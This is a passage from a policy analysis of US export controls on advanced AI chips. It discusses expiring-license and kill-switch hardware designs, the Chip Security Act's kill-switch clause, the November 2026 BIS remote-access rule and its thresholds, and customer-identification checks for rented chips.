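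The regulator still has to find out which chips to refuse. If a front company sends 1,000 chips to Shenzhen but claims they are in Malaysia when it requests new licenses, it will keep receiving the licenses until an inspection or location check shows that the claim is false. Expiring licenses therefore make detection more valuable. The regulator could require a successful location check before each renewal, but it would then need another way to renew licenses for honest owners whose chips are offline.

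The scheme depends on two private keys, the regulator's for signing licenses and the manufacturer's for signing firmware. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licenses, and anyone who stole the manufacturer's could remove the license requirement. The chip also needs protected memory, so that an owner can't erase the chip's record of which licenses it has used. Petrie concludes from public documents that the H100 probably has the necessary features, although it's unclear how much protected memory is free. An attacker with laboratory equipment might still defeat these features.

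His 2025 design is meant to withstand such an attacker. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which controls an essential operation and checks its own licenses. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. The blocks store only public keys, so they hold no secret to extract. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100-sized chip. Manufacturers would have to build the blocks into new chips, though.

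Errors are easier to correct with expiring licenses than with a kill switch. If the regulator wrongly refuses a renewal, the owner has until the current license expires to get the decision changed, and even after that, a new license restores the chip. Longer licenses give honest owners more protection against mistakes and network failures, but they also let a diverted chip run longer after the regulator stops renewing its license. Petrie suggests a license should last long enough, perhaps days, for the owner to restore communication after an outage.

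### Reduced performance and the state of the designs

A chip can be restricted without being shut down completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full shutdown is too drastic because not every threat calls for one and it would interrupt other jobs on the same system. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that run at reduced capacity after a license expires, or that lose only one capability, such as fast memory transfers. Slowing the connections between chips would make large training runs harder while leaving many smaller jobs unaffected.

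Slowing a chip instead of disabling it makes errors less harmful, but it also leaves a smuggler with a chip that still works well enough to use or sell. Errors may also still do considerable harm to honest owners. Chips in a large training run usually have to wait for one another at each step, so a few chips slowed by mistake could delay thousands.

| Design | Trigger | Works offline? | Effect of an error | Maturity |
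|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote kill switch | "Off" command | No | Sudden stop, possibly permanent | Nvidia says its GPUs have none |
| Geofence | Wrong or unproven location | Only if "unproven" means "stop" | Stops chips that have poor signals | 5G version simulated |
| Expiring license, in firmware | No new license | Yes | Stops when the license runs out | Published design; H100 may have the necessary parts |
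| Expiring license, in security blocks | No new license | Yes | Stops when the license runs out | Published design; needs new chips |
| Reduced performance | Any of the above | Depends on the trigger | Slower work | Research |

Some of the components are already in use. Many computers refuse to start if their firmware lacks a valid signature, and Intel sells licenses that unlock certain features of its chips. But O'Gara and colleagues described research on licensing for AI chips as "nascent" in 2025. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari classed on-chip metering, including Petrie's security blocks, as still needing research and development, and noted the lack of functional prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop such a system, and that it would take another 4 years to become widespread. If they began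 in 2027, it would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035.

The firmware version could arrive much sooner. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust one about six. But the update would work only on chips whose owners installed it. Petrie suggests making it a condition of warranty coverage or future purchases, which might persuade a Malaysian cloud company to install it. The holder of a smuggled chip in Shenzhen would have no reason to do so, and the hundreds of thousands of chips already diverted would therefore probably keep working.

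### Whether to disable chips

Disabling diverted chips is useful because detection alone does not recover them. Suppose a smuggled chip would otherwise work for five years, or 260 weeks, and needs a new license every week. If BIS discovers the diversion after three months and stops renewing the license, the buyer gets about 14 weeks of use, or 5 percent of the chip's working life. With detection alone, the buyer gets all 260 weeks. Few people would pay $22,500 for a chip that might stop working in a few months, so disabling could deter purchases as well as limit the damage from them. The benefit depends on fast detection. If BIS took two years to discover the diversion, the buyer would get 40 percent of the chip's working life.

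*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes both geofencing and periodic authorization to disable diverted chips. It presents them as ways to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security or a replacement for export controls. Disabling might also let the United States relax some restrictions. If BIS were confident that a chip would stop working in China, it would have less reason to refuse sales to countries where smugglers operate.

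The first argument against disabling chips is that some alerts will be false. An honest owner can answer a false alert with an email or a video call, but if the chips are shut down in response, customers' work is interrupted before anyone has investigated. If a hospital or a bank relied on the chips, the damage could be much greater than the benefit of stopping a few smuggled ones. Leases and long licenses reduce this risk but give smugglers more time.

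A central off-switch would also attract attackers. Petrie considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the key that signs licenses. Every chip would then stop when its allowance ran out, even if its owner had followed every rule. He recommends keeping backups of the key in several places and requiring several parties to approve each license. These measures protect well against one stolen or lost key, but they wouldn't remove the risk from flaws in the firmware.

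Allied governments might worry less about hackers disabling their chips than about the US government doing so. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares chip controls to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying, partly over concerns about US control through its software. The comparison there is about tracking, but it fits disabling better, since a government that can refuse to renew licenses can shut down another country's data centers during a trade dispute. This fear has some basis in the proposals, because Petrie lists as a benefit of his 2024 design that regulators could withhold licenses more broadly if someone discovered dangerous capabilities in an AI model.

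Sharing the power to shut down chips could help. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of an approved group. Malaysia might accept a system in which the United States alone couldn't shut down Malaysia's chips, but a group that included Malaysia might be slow to act against a Malaysian company.

Lost sales are the hardest cost to predict. CSIS warns that foreign suppliers could present themselves as more neutral, even if their chips were no better. A customer with no good substitute for Nvidia's chips might reluctantly accept an off-switch but start looking for an alternative. The lost sales could therefore appear only years later, when competing chips had improved.

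For now, the arguments for disabling diverted chips mainly support more research. Designs that would work offline haven't been tested against owners trying to defeat them, and they can't disable chips that smugglers have already moved. A remote kill switch would be easier to deploy, but it would let whoever controls it disable honest customers' chips, and it wouldn't work on smuggled chips kept offline.

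### The back-door dispute

Nvidia has publicly rejected such mechanisms, saying in a statement quoted by the CAIS Action Fund that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. According to CSIS, the regulator cited US experts' claims that the chips could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales weeks earlier. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had any back doors.

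Nvidia still faced the accusation when it later developed its location software. TRT World reports that the Chinese regulator had questioned whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, and that Nvidia again denied this. Nvidia stressed that customers would install the software themselves, and it has also argued that software features under the user's control are not hardware back doors.

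That distinction is reasonable, since a back door is hidden access and a license requirement that Nvidia announced openly would not be hidden. But the requirement would still let an outsider stop the chip, and a Chinese buyer worried about losing a data center has little reason to care whether the mechanism was secret.

A denial about today's chips also does not cover future firmware. Nvidia signs the firmware its GPUs accept, and Petrie's work suggests that an update could add a license requirement to an H100. A foreign regulator therefore has some reason to ask about updates, but this is not evidence that the H20 contained an off-switch. Independent reviews of each update would be more reassuring than Nvidia's word, especially if owners could decline an update and keep using their chips.

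Both sides also discuss the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to read messages. CSIS calls the parallels with the Chip Security Act "striking" because distrust of the Clipper chip damaged US companies' reputations and gave foreign competitors a selling point. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check needs no new hardware and cannot read any data. That is a convincing account of what the check can do, but CSIS may still be right about how customers would react. An off-switch would be more like the Clipper chip, because a government or its chosen agent would hold keys that affected every customer.

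### The Act's kill-switch clause

Sponsors of the Chip Security Act added language to address these fears. Under the June 2026 text, the section cannot be read as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a covered chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The CAIS Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) says more narrowly that the clause in the March committee version keeps required mechanisms from affecting how the chips function. The June wording is weaker than either description. Under it, the Act can't be read as ordering the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, but the wording doesn't prohibit the Secretary from requiring one or companies from selling chips that have one.

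The Act would let the Secretary require enhanced security mechanisms later, and it is unclear from the clause whether the Secretary could choose a disabling mechanism that the Act doesn't demand. A court might well take the clause as a sign that Congress didn't intend to grant that power. But the same list of rules preserves the department's enforcement authority under other laws. If one of those laws allowed BIS to make an off-switch a condition of an export license, the clause would not take that power away. It also wouldn't stop Nvidia from adding an off-switch voluntarily.

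Earlier drafts were more open to disabling chips. The Senate companion to Rep. Huizenga's 2025 bill had no kill-switch clause and called for a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted this as a study of reduced performance or a kill switch. The June 2026 text drops that phrase, although the Secretary could still study any other method of preventing unauthorized use. Dropping the phrase is good evidence that the sponsors wanted to move away from disabling chips, but it does not ban the practice.

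Eastland reports that the Act changed little before congressional leaders cleared it for the defense bill in December, so the clause probably survived. But a small change, such as replacing "direct" with "permit", would make it much stronger.

### An authorized chip with an unknown tenant

Even if the eight-GPU server in Malaysia had both a geofence and an expiring license, engineers at the Chinese firm's subsidiary could log in and train a model. The geofence would let the server run because it is in Malaysia, and BIS would renew the license because the Singapore company still owns the server.

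CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore might serve a US university or a Chinese military contractor. BIS could ask license applicants to name their tenants and the intended use, but an operator could lie. If BIS learned from another source that a tenant was prohibited, it could cut that tenant off by refusing to renew an expiring license.

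## Renting chips abroad and the November 2026 remote-access rule

A company that may not buy an H100 can often rent one that never leaves its authorized data center. A rental usually goes like this:

1. A company outside China buys the chips for its own data center, so the buyer and destination on the shipping papers are true.
2. A Chinese tenant rents a number of chips for a fixed period, and the operator gives the tenant's engineers accounts.
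3. The engineers upload their code and data and start the job from their own offices.
4. When the job is done, they download the results, and the chips are free for the next job.

The download can be small even after a very large training job. A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up one terabyte, which can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Weights trained for months on thousands of chips in Malaysia could therefore be sent to Shenzhen in an afternoon, and every location check during those months would correctly place the chips in Malaysia.

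Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider shows how large a rental can be. At 36,000 TPP per chip, the deal covers 540 million TPP, equal to about 34,000 H100s. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is another large tenant. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis called it a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-center capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Patel's account is weaker evidence of scale than the Tencent deal because he gave no chip numbers and a gigawatt figure covers everything in a data center.

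National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as controls on China tightened. Import figures can't show how many of those chips were rented to Chinese customers and how many were smuggled into China.

### The law before November 2026

The October 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power as a service, according to the National Law Review. BIS had generally advised that cloud computing was outside the EAR, which suggested that such rentals were allowed.

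BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models. It required a license for chip exports worldwide, with caps for many countries, according to Mondaq. The caps would have indirectly limited rentals by reducing the number of chips available abroad. But companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and by then the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule.

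BIS issued a policy statement at the same time, summarized in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It warned suppliers about cloud companies that trained AI models for firms headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Supplying such a cloud company was a red flag that the supplier had to investigate, because the model might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List. Because the warning concerned these uses, an operator renting chips to a Chinese shopping site could reasonably think the statement had little to do with its business.

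The unenforced rule had also moved the 2023 headquarters test for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide license requirement, so exporters asked whether the test had lapsed with the rest of the rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, said that BIS was still enforcing it. The guidance added that genuine data-center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using chips they already had "because of this guidance, until further notice", but it did not mention remote access.

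Congress was meanwhile considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority to control access to AI chips through cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate and will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in January 2027. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advocated for the bill.

BIS (2026) then acted without it, announcing an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, to keep companies from circumventing the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the details. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a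 sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

### The threshold in section 744.24

The core of the rule is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a license to export or reexport AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows they are destined for a data center providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The section also covers servers and related software and technology. It applies to data centers in any foreign country, including data centers that US companies operate.

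The supplier needs the license because of what will happen to the hardware, and renting out computing power is not itself an export. A chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, so section 744.24 would apparently not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas, though other US laws could still apply.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s. Dividing 12,000,000 by each chip's approximate TPP gives a more precise count.

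| Hardware | Approximate TPP each | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without an individual license, more than twice the threshold. At the price Hao Global paid, 758 H100s would cost about $17 million, which is more than most university departments can spend but very little for Tencent. Tencent's 15,000 B200s have 45 times the threshold. The eight-GPU server in Malaysia from earlier sections has about 1 percent of it, so if its tenant rents nothing else, section 744.24 would probably not apply.

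TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a tenant can use at once, not how much work it can do over time. A tenant who rents 757 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, yet gets as many chip-hours as one who rents about 9,000 for a month and reaches about twelve times the threshold. The limit still has some effect, because a company in a hurry to release a model may not want to wait a year, and some models are too large to train efficiently on so few chips.

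The threshold applies to the combined total of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so operators can't avoid the threshold just by putting the chips in separate buildings. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Indonesia, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, and the two together provide about 15.8 million. Whether the operator needs a license depends on how the two sites work together.

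### One customer or all of them together

Law firms describe the threshold differently, and the difference could decide whether an operator needs a license. National Law Review refers to access by "a company" headquartered in a covered country, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also uses the singular. The singular could mean that the operator counts each customer separately. Morrison Foerster, A&O Shearman and Holland & Knight write "companies" or "entities", which could mean that the operator adds up access by all its covered customers.

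Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same data center. Each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but their combined access of about 12.7 million TPP exceeds it.

WilmerHale, which describes the counting method most clearly, says BIS counts the access that companies covered by the rule receive at one data center or across linked ones. This description favors adding the companies' access together. The rule's purpose does too, because if BIS counted each customer separately, one data center could rent tens of thousands of chips to Chinese companies without a license, as long as no customer had more than 757 H100s. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest, which makes most sense if BIS counts those customers together.

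The combined count is therefore the more likely reading, but the wording is ambiguous because a plural such as "companies" can refer to customers one at a time, much as a speed limit for "cars" applies to each car. Until BIS clarifies the point, an operator that wants to be safe would have to count all its covered customers together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the counting method among the main issues for public comment.

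### Indirect access and the supplier's knowledge

The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a covered company, so the tenant doesn't have to be Chinese. Holland & Knight quotes the rule's preamble, which extends the license requirement to a tenant from elsewhere that trains AI models (the rule's term for AI is "super intelligence") for a company in a D:5 country, takes part in the training, or provides models to such a company. If a Singapore start-up rented 1,000 H100s to build a model for a company in Beijing, the supplier could need a license even though the operator's only customer was in Singapore.

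The part about providing models could reach much further. A European developer might rent 5,000 H100s to train a general-purpose model and later sell access to hundreds of companies, one of them in Shanghai. It is unclear from the preamble whether all 5,000 chips would count, or only those that answer the Shanghai customer's queries. Under the first reading, one small sale would trigger a very large license requirement, while the second would leave out the chips' use in training.

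The supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, a term with the same broad meaning as elsewhere in the EAR, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A note in the rule also requires suppliers to obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers.

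If the data center won't or can't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a restricted use, according to Holland & Knight, WilmerHale and Katten. A&O Shearman, Jones Day and the National Law Review instead describe the missing information as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before proceeding. In most cases the practical result would be the same, since a supplier with no answers should stop the sale. But a supplier facing a red flag can still look for other evidence, such as public ownership records. A presumption also leaves the supplier worse off in an enforcement case, because the case starts from the assumption that the supplier knew.

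Operators would have to decide how much of this to disclose. A neocloud's tenant list is commercially valuable, and some of its suppliers may also sell to its competitors.

### Chips already installed

Section 744.24 also applies to chips that operators already have. WilmerHale quotes BIS as saying that a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" counts as a transfer within the country, which needs authorization. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 2,000 H100s to a local bank. The bank's contract ends in 2027, and a Chinese company takes over 800 of the chips, gaining access to about 12.7 million TPP. The operator then needs a license, even though nobody has sold or moved a chip.

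The operator needs the license even if it had no part in importing the chips. So that operators know this, anyone who ships covered chips without needing a license must warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use would require one.

Existing rentals have a separate deadline. A data center that was already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies, and wants to continue, must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027. Applying by that date may not be enough, so BIS would have to decide quickly while also handling new applications for shipments to several countries. According to Morrison Foerster, operators who miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions" under the rule.

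BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose. Jones Day reads it as more than 12 million TPP, and A&O Shearman considers a similar reading reasonable. An operator slightly below that number can't be certain that BIS agrees, although using the same number for old and new rentals would be simple.

Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) reports that BIS will review applications under the new section case by case. That is more favorable to applicants than the presumption of denial that usually applies when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary wants to obtain the chips itself. BIS could, for example, approve a limited rental on condition that the operator report how the tenant uses the chips. But operators will have little idea what BIS will accept until it has decided some cases.

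### The exclusion for recommender systems

The exclusion for commercial recommender systems could let a Chinese shopping or video company use thousands of chips without a license under section 744.24, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. But it covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and not anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A system that picks ten shoes to show a customer would qualify, but apparently not if it also used a language model to write a sentence about each pair. Many companies are adding such features, so the exclusion may become less useful over time.

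The exclusion makes sense as policy if BIS worries mainly about Chinese companies developing advanced models and much less about their product rankings. But the same H100s could also train a language model, so the supplier's report is only as reliable as what the operator and tenant say they will do.

### Licenses for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS chose these five countries because it saw a high risk that chips would be diverted from them, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others.

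The exemption for recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent applies only if the supplier reports monthly to BIS, and it does not extend to section 744.24. A US cloud company can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a destination license, but the new restrictions would still apply if it rented enough of them to Chinese tenants.

For other buyers, the destination license gives BIS a chance to ask about tenants before the chips leave. It also makes several diversion routes described in earlier sections harder to use. In the Lui case, servers allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur as shipments that needed no license. The same order would now need one, so a smuggler would have to deceive BIS as well as the seller. Smugglers could instead switch to a country that isn't on the list.

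BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists possible consequences, including import restrictions, new license requirements and a worse export-control status for the country. Because these would also affect companies that have never rented out a chip, they give governments a reason to supervise local data centers, but they may also cause resentment.

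### Whether the rentals were already illegal

In the preamble, BIS claims that the 2023 rule already restricted some of these rentals. It argues that chips can be "for an entity" in China even when someone else receives them. Its examples are a Chinese company that bought the chips, directly or indirectly, and one that was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, which BIS defines as using more than 50 percent of the data center's computing power. BIS advises anyone who violated the 2023 rule to disclose the violation voluntarily.

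If BIS is right, some large data-center projects of the past three years may have begun with an illegal shipment. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and the National Law Review treats them as a retroactive ban.

BIS's case is fairly strong where a Chinese company was effectively the buyer. Megaspeed's contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary already raise that possibility. The case is weaker where a tenant simply used most of a data center. The 2023 rule did not mention remote users, and BIS itself advised that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS told operators that they could keep using their chips, though it can reply that this sentence dealt only with the effects of that guidance. A supplier in 2024 would have had little reason to calculate what share of a data center each tenant would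 use.

The 2023 requirement applies to an export, reexport or transfer, so it also depends on whom the chips were for when they shipped. If an operator bought chips for its general business and a Chinese tenant rented most of them a year later, BIS would find it hard to argue that the original shipment was for that tenant. A contract signed before the purchase would be much better evidence.

Nvidia reportedly told neoclouds to limit their Chinese clients to 49 percent. If that figure refers to computing power, an operator who followed it would stay just below BIS's test for a primary user. But the new section sets its threshold as an amount instead of a share, so keeping to 49 percent does not protect a large operator. The examples below assume that one Chinese company rents H100s at a site with no links to other data centers.

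| Chips at the site | Chips the Chinese company rents | More than half of the site? | More than 12,000,000 TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | No | Yes |

In the last example, the operator obeys the 49 percent limit but still provides more than six times the threshold. At any site with more than about 1,550 H100s, renting 49 percent to Chinese clients would exceed 12,000,000 TPP in total. In the first example, by contrast, a tenant with 60 chips is far below the new threshold, but on BIS's reading the original shipment may have needed a license because the tenant uses most of a very small site.

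### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS's powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale questions whether the Act authorizes all of the new rule, which appears to cover both chip exports and a service that foreign companies provide with chips they already own. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, so a court could ask why the agency wanted Congress to grant a power it now claims it already had.

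That argument is limited because an agency may support a bill to remove doubt about a power it believes it already has. Congress's failure to pass a bill is also weak evidence of what an older law means, and senators can have many reasons for not voting on a bill.

Some parts of the rule are more vulnerable to legal challenge than others. When a supplier ships new chips to Malaysia knowing that a Chinese company will use them, BIS is regulating an export according to its expected use, as it has long done with other goods. A challenger would have a better argument when an operator accepts a new tenant, because no chip crosses a border or changes hands, and BIS has to call the change of use a transfer to bring it under the rule.

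The 90-day deadline may be the hardest part to defend. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition the license would lift. If continuing an old rental isn't otherwise illegal, the operator would be asking permission to do something already allowed. That may explain why the stated consequence is future export restrictions rather than a penalty for the rental itself.

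An operator could win this argument and still prefer to comply. BIS decides many of the licenses for the operator's next chips, can inform a company individually that specified shipments need a license, and can add the company to the Entity List. A neocloud that depends on new Nvidia hardware may not want to spend two years suing BIS.

### Effects on operators and on China's chip industry

Operators with large Chinese tenants must get a license, cut the rental below the threshold, restrict it to recommender systems, or end it. Those who bought chips to serve one Chinese customer have the most to lose, because they may still owe money on the hardware after the customer leaves. Katten lists companies that finance data centers among those the rule may affect. A lender would want to know how much of a borrower's income comes from tenants who might need a license by February.

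Data center operators that lose Chinese tenants could replace them where demand for AI chips is high. That would be harder if the data center was designed for one customer, or if many operators in the same country lost Chinese tenants at once. Operators without Chinese customers would mostly face paperwork, although that includes finding out who owns each tenant and whether the tenant supplies models to a covered company.

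The effect on China's chip industry is harder to predict. Chinese developers who can't rent Nvidia chips have more reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers. The extra revenue would help those makers improve their products, and developers would have to adapt their software to the new chips and might then not want to switch back. An argument for allowing at least some rentals is that they keep developers dependent on hardware that a foreign operator can take away.

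But the new demand will help Chinese chipmakers only as far as they can increase production. If their factories are already at full capacity, prices and waiting times would rise first, and Chinese developers would have less computing power in the meantime. That delay is much of what the United States hopes to achieve with its controls. How long it would last depends on how quickly Chinese factories can expand, which the remote-access rule does not limit.

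Chinese companies could also try to replace rented Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend chips in data centers abroad. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips "risks violating" the EAR. A Malaysian operator that needs US suppliers would have reason to take the warning seriously, but a data center in China that has already lost access to Nvidia's best chips has much less to fear. The two policies together may therefore move more of the work back to China.

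## Identifying the customer behind rented chips

Since 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies AI chips to a foreign data center has had to find out who rents them. An honest operator can usually name the company that signed the contract, but a different company may be using the chips, and a third may receive the results.

### Account holder, user and beneficiary

The Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a company in Beijing might rent them through a reseller instead of directly from the Malaysian operator. The reseller would then be the account holder, which signs the operator's contract and pays its bills. The user, who issues the commands, might be an engineer at the start-up, a freelancer or anyone else with the password. The beneficiary would be the company in Beijing, which gets the model.

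The November 2026 rule "looks through the direct customer", as Katten puts it, so it can cover a rental because of the beneficiary even if the other two have no connection to China. The user's location matters much less. If a Singaporean engineer works for a company whose ultimate parent is in China, the rule covers that company's access even if she never leaves Singapore. A German carmaker doesn't become a covered company because one of its engineers logs in while visiting Shanghai.

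### What an operator can find out

Operators already hold some of the evidence. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), they collect a wide range of customer information, some of it for billing, and may also record how busy each chip is.

Registration papers give a customer's legal name, address and directors. They are easy to check, but a shell company's papers can be genuine. Hao Global, for example, was a real Texas company, but its office was vacant.

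Ownership records are more useful because they can reveal the beneficial owner, the person who owns or controls the company even if the company is registered in someone else's name. The National Law Review quotes BIS as saying that it looks at ownership under the November rule to keep companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Sometimes the records don't identify the beneficial owner. Anyone checking Megaspeed's ownership would have reached the Singapore firm Swiftdata, whose ultimate ownership is still unclear.

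In sanctions screening, the operator compares the names it has with government lists such as the Entity List. This works only for names that are already listed. Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, was added to the Entity List in November 2026, so a search for its name a month earlier would not have found it there. An ownership check could have led to Alibaba.

The postponed affiliates rule would make ownership matter for list screening too. The rule would cover a company if listed entities own at least 50 percent of it, individually or together (K&L Gates, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2025). If one listed company owned 30 percent of a tenant and another owned 25 percent, the tenant would be covered even though its own name was on no list.

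Payment records show which bank account the payment came from. A payment from an unrelated company is a good reason to ask questions, as it would have been in the Lui case, where shipping companies allegedly paid for the servers.

Login records show the internet address, time and account for each connection. A VPN can disguise the address, and working hours do little to distinguish users in Beijing from those in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, because all three cities share a time zone. A drop in activity during China's National Day holiday in early October would be better evidence that a team is based in China, but would not prove it.

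The operator can also ask what the chips are for and compare the answer with the customer's business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory that uses an unusually large amount of computing power. They rate this check's effectiveness as low because a sophisticated customer could set up or buy a front company whose business explains the demand. The start-up in the example could truthfully say that it trains language models and leave out whom it trains them for.

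### Where the evidence stops

The table shows what the Malaysian operator can learn when a reseller stands between it and the start-up.

| Evidence | What the operator sees | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Registration papers | The reseller's name, address and directors | The reseller |
| Ownership records | The reseller's owners, as far as registries disclose them | The reseller's owners |
| Sanctions screening | Whether any known name is on a list | The last name the operator knows |
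| Payment records | The account that pays the operator | The reseller, unless someone else pays |
| Login records | Connections to the operator's machines | The start-up's engineers, if they connect directly |
| Declared use | Whatever the reseller passes on | The last party that tells the truth |

Without the reseller's help, the operator can probably trace users beyond the reseller only through the login records, which identify an account or an address more reliably than a person. The reseller has its own records of the start-up. The start-up's bank records show the payment from Beijing, and its contract with the Beijing company includes the promise to deliver a model. The operator ordinarily has no right to see the bank records or the contract.

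The operator could try to obtain that right by contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says operators may need to see their customers' customers, and warns that existing contracts may not give them the information they need. A new contract could require the reseller to identify each tenant, and each tenant to disclose any company it trains models for. The operator could then end the rental if the answers proved false, but it would still be relying on statements from parties with something to lose by being honest.

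### KYC checks and audits

Avellar and Grunewald designed their know-your-customer (KYC) proposals mainly for companies that sell chips. Sellers already collect basic company information, and the proposal would add a fuller check for cases that BIS considers high-risk:

1. The seller collects the customer's registration details, ownership structure, senior executives, intended use and data-center addresses, along with a statement that the chips will have no military or weapons use.
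2. It screens the names against US sanctions and export-control lists, and looks for hidden links to restricted companies. Commercial platforms such as WireScreen can automate much of this.
3. It submits a signed form to BIS, confirming that it screened the customer, verified the ownership and resolved any red flags.

An operator could follow the same steps with its tenants. The automated search depends on the platform's data, so a company with a complicated structure and few public records could pass. Avellar and Grunewald rate the check's effectiveness as medium and say it is suited to screening before a sale, not to ongoing monitoring. That limit matters more for rentals, because a tenant can take on a client in Beijing long after passing the check.

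Independent auditors accredited by BIS would establish whether the company did the check properly. They would file a standard report on each customer above a certain size, covering its owners, intended use, screening results, red flags and overall risk. They would also look for "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for. BIS's software would compare the reports with export licenses and shipping records, and flag any large buyer without a report. BIS staff would then review the high-risk cases.

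The comparison with shipping records is the best part of the design, because a seller can't hide a customer just by failing to report it. Rentals leave no shipping record, so the comparison would be weaker for them. BIS could use the operator's bills and allocation logs (records of which chips each customer had, and when), but the operator writes those too. Even a perfect audit would confirm only that the operator asked the right questions and followed up on odd answers, so a tenant who lied convincingly could still go undetected.

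### Measuring how much a customer used

An auditor who can't establish who benefits from a rental may still be able to establish how much computing it involved. In Avellar and Grunewald's compute provisioning audits, operators would report each large customer's total twice a year. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication:

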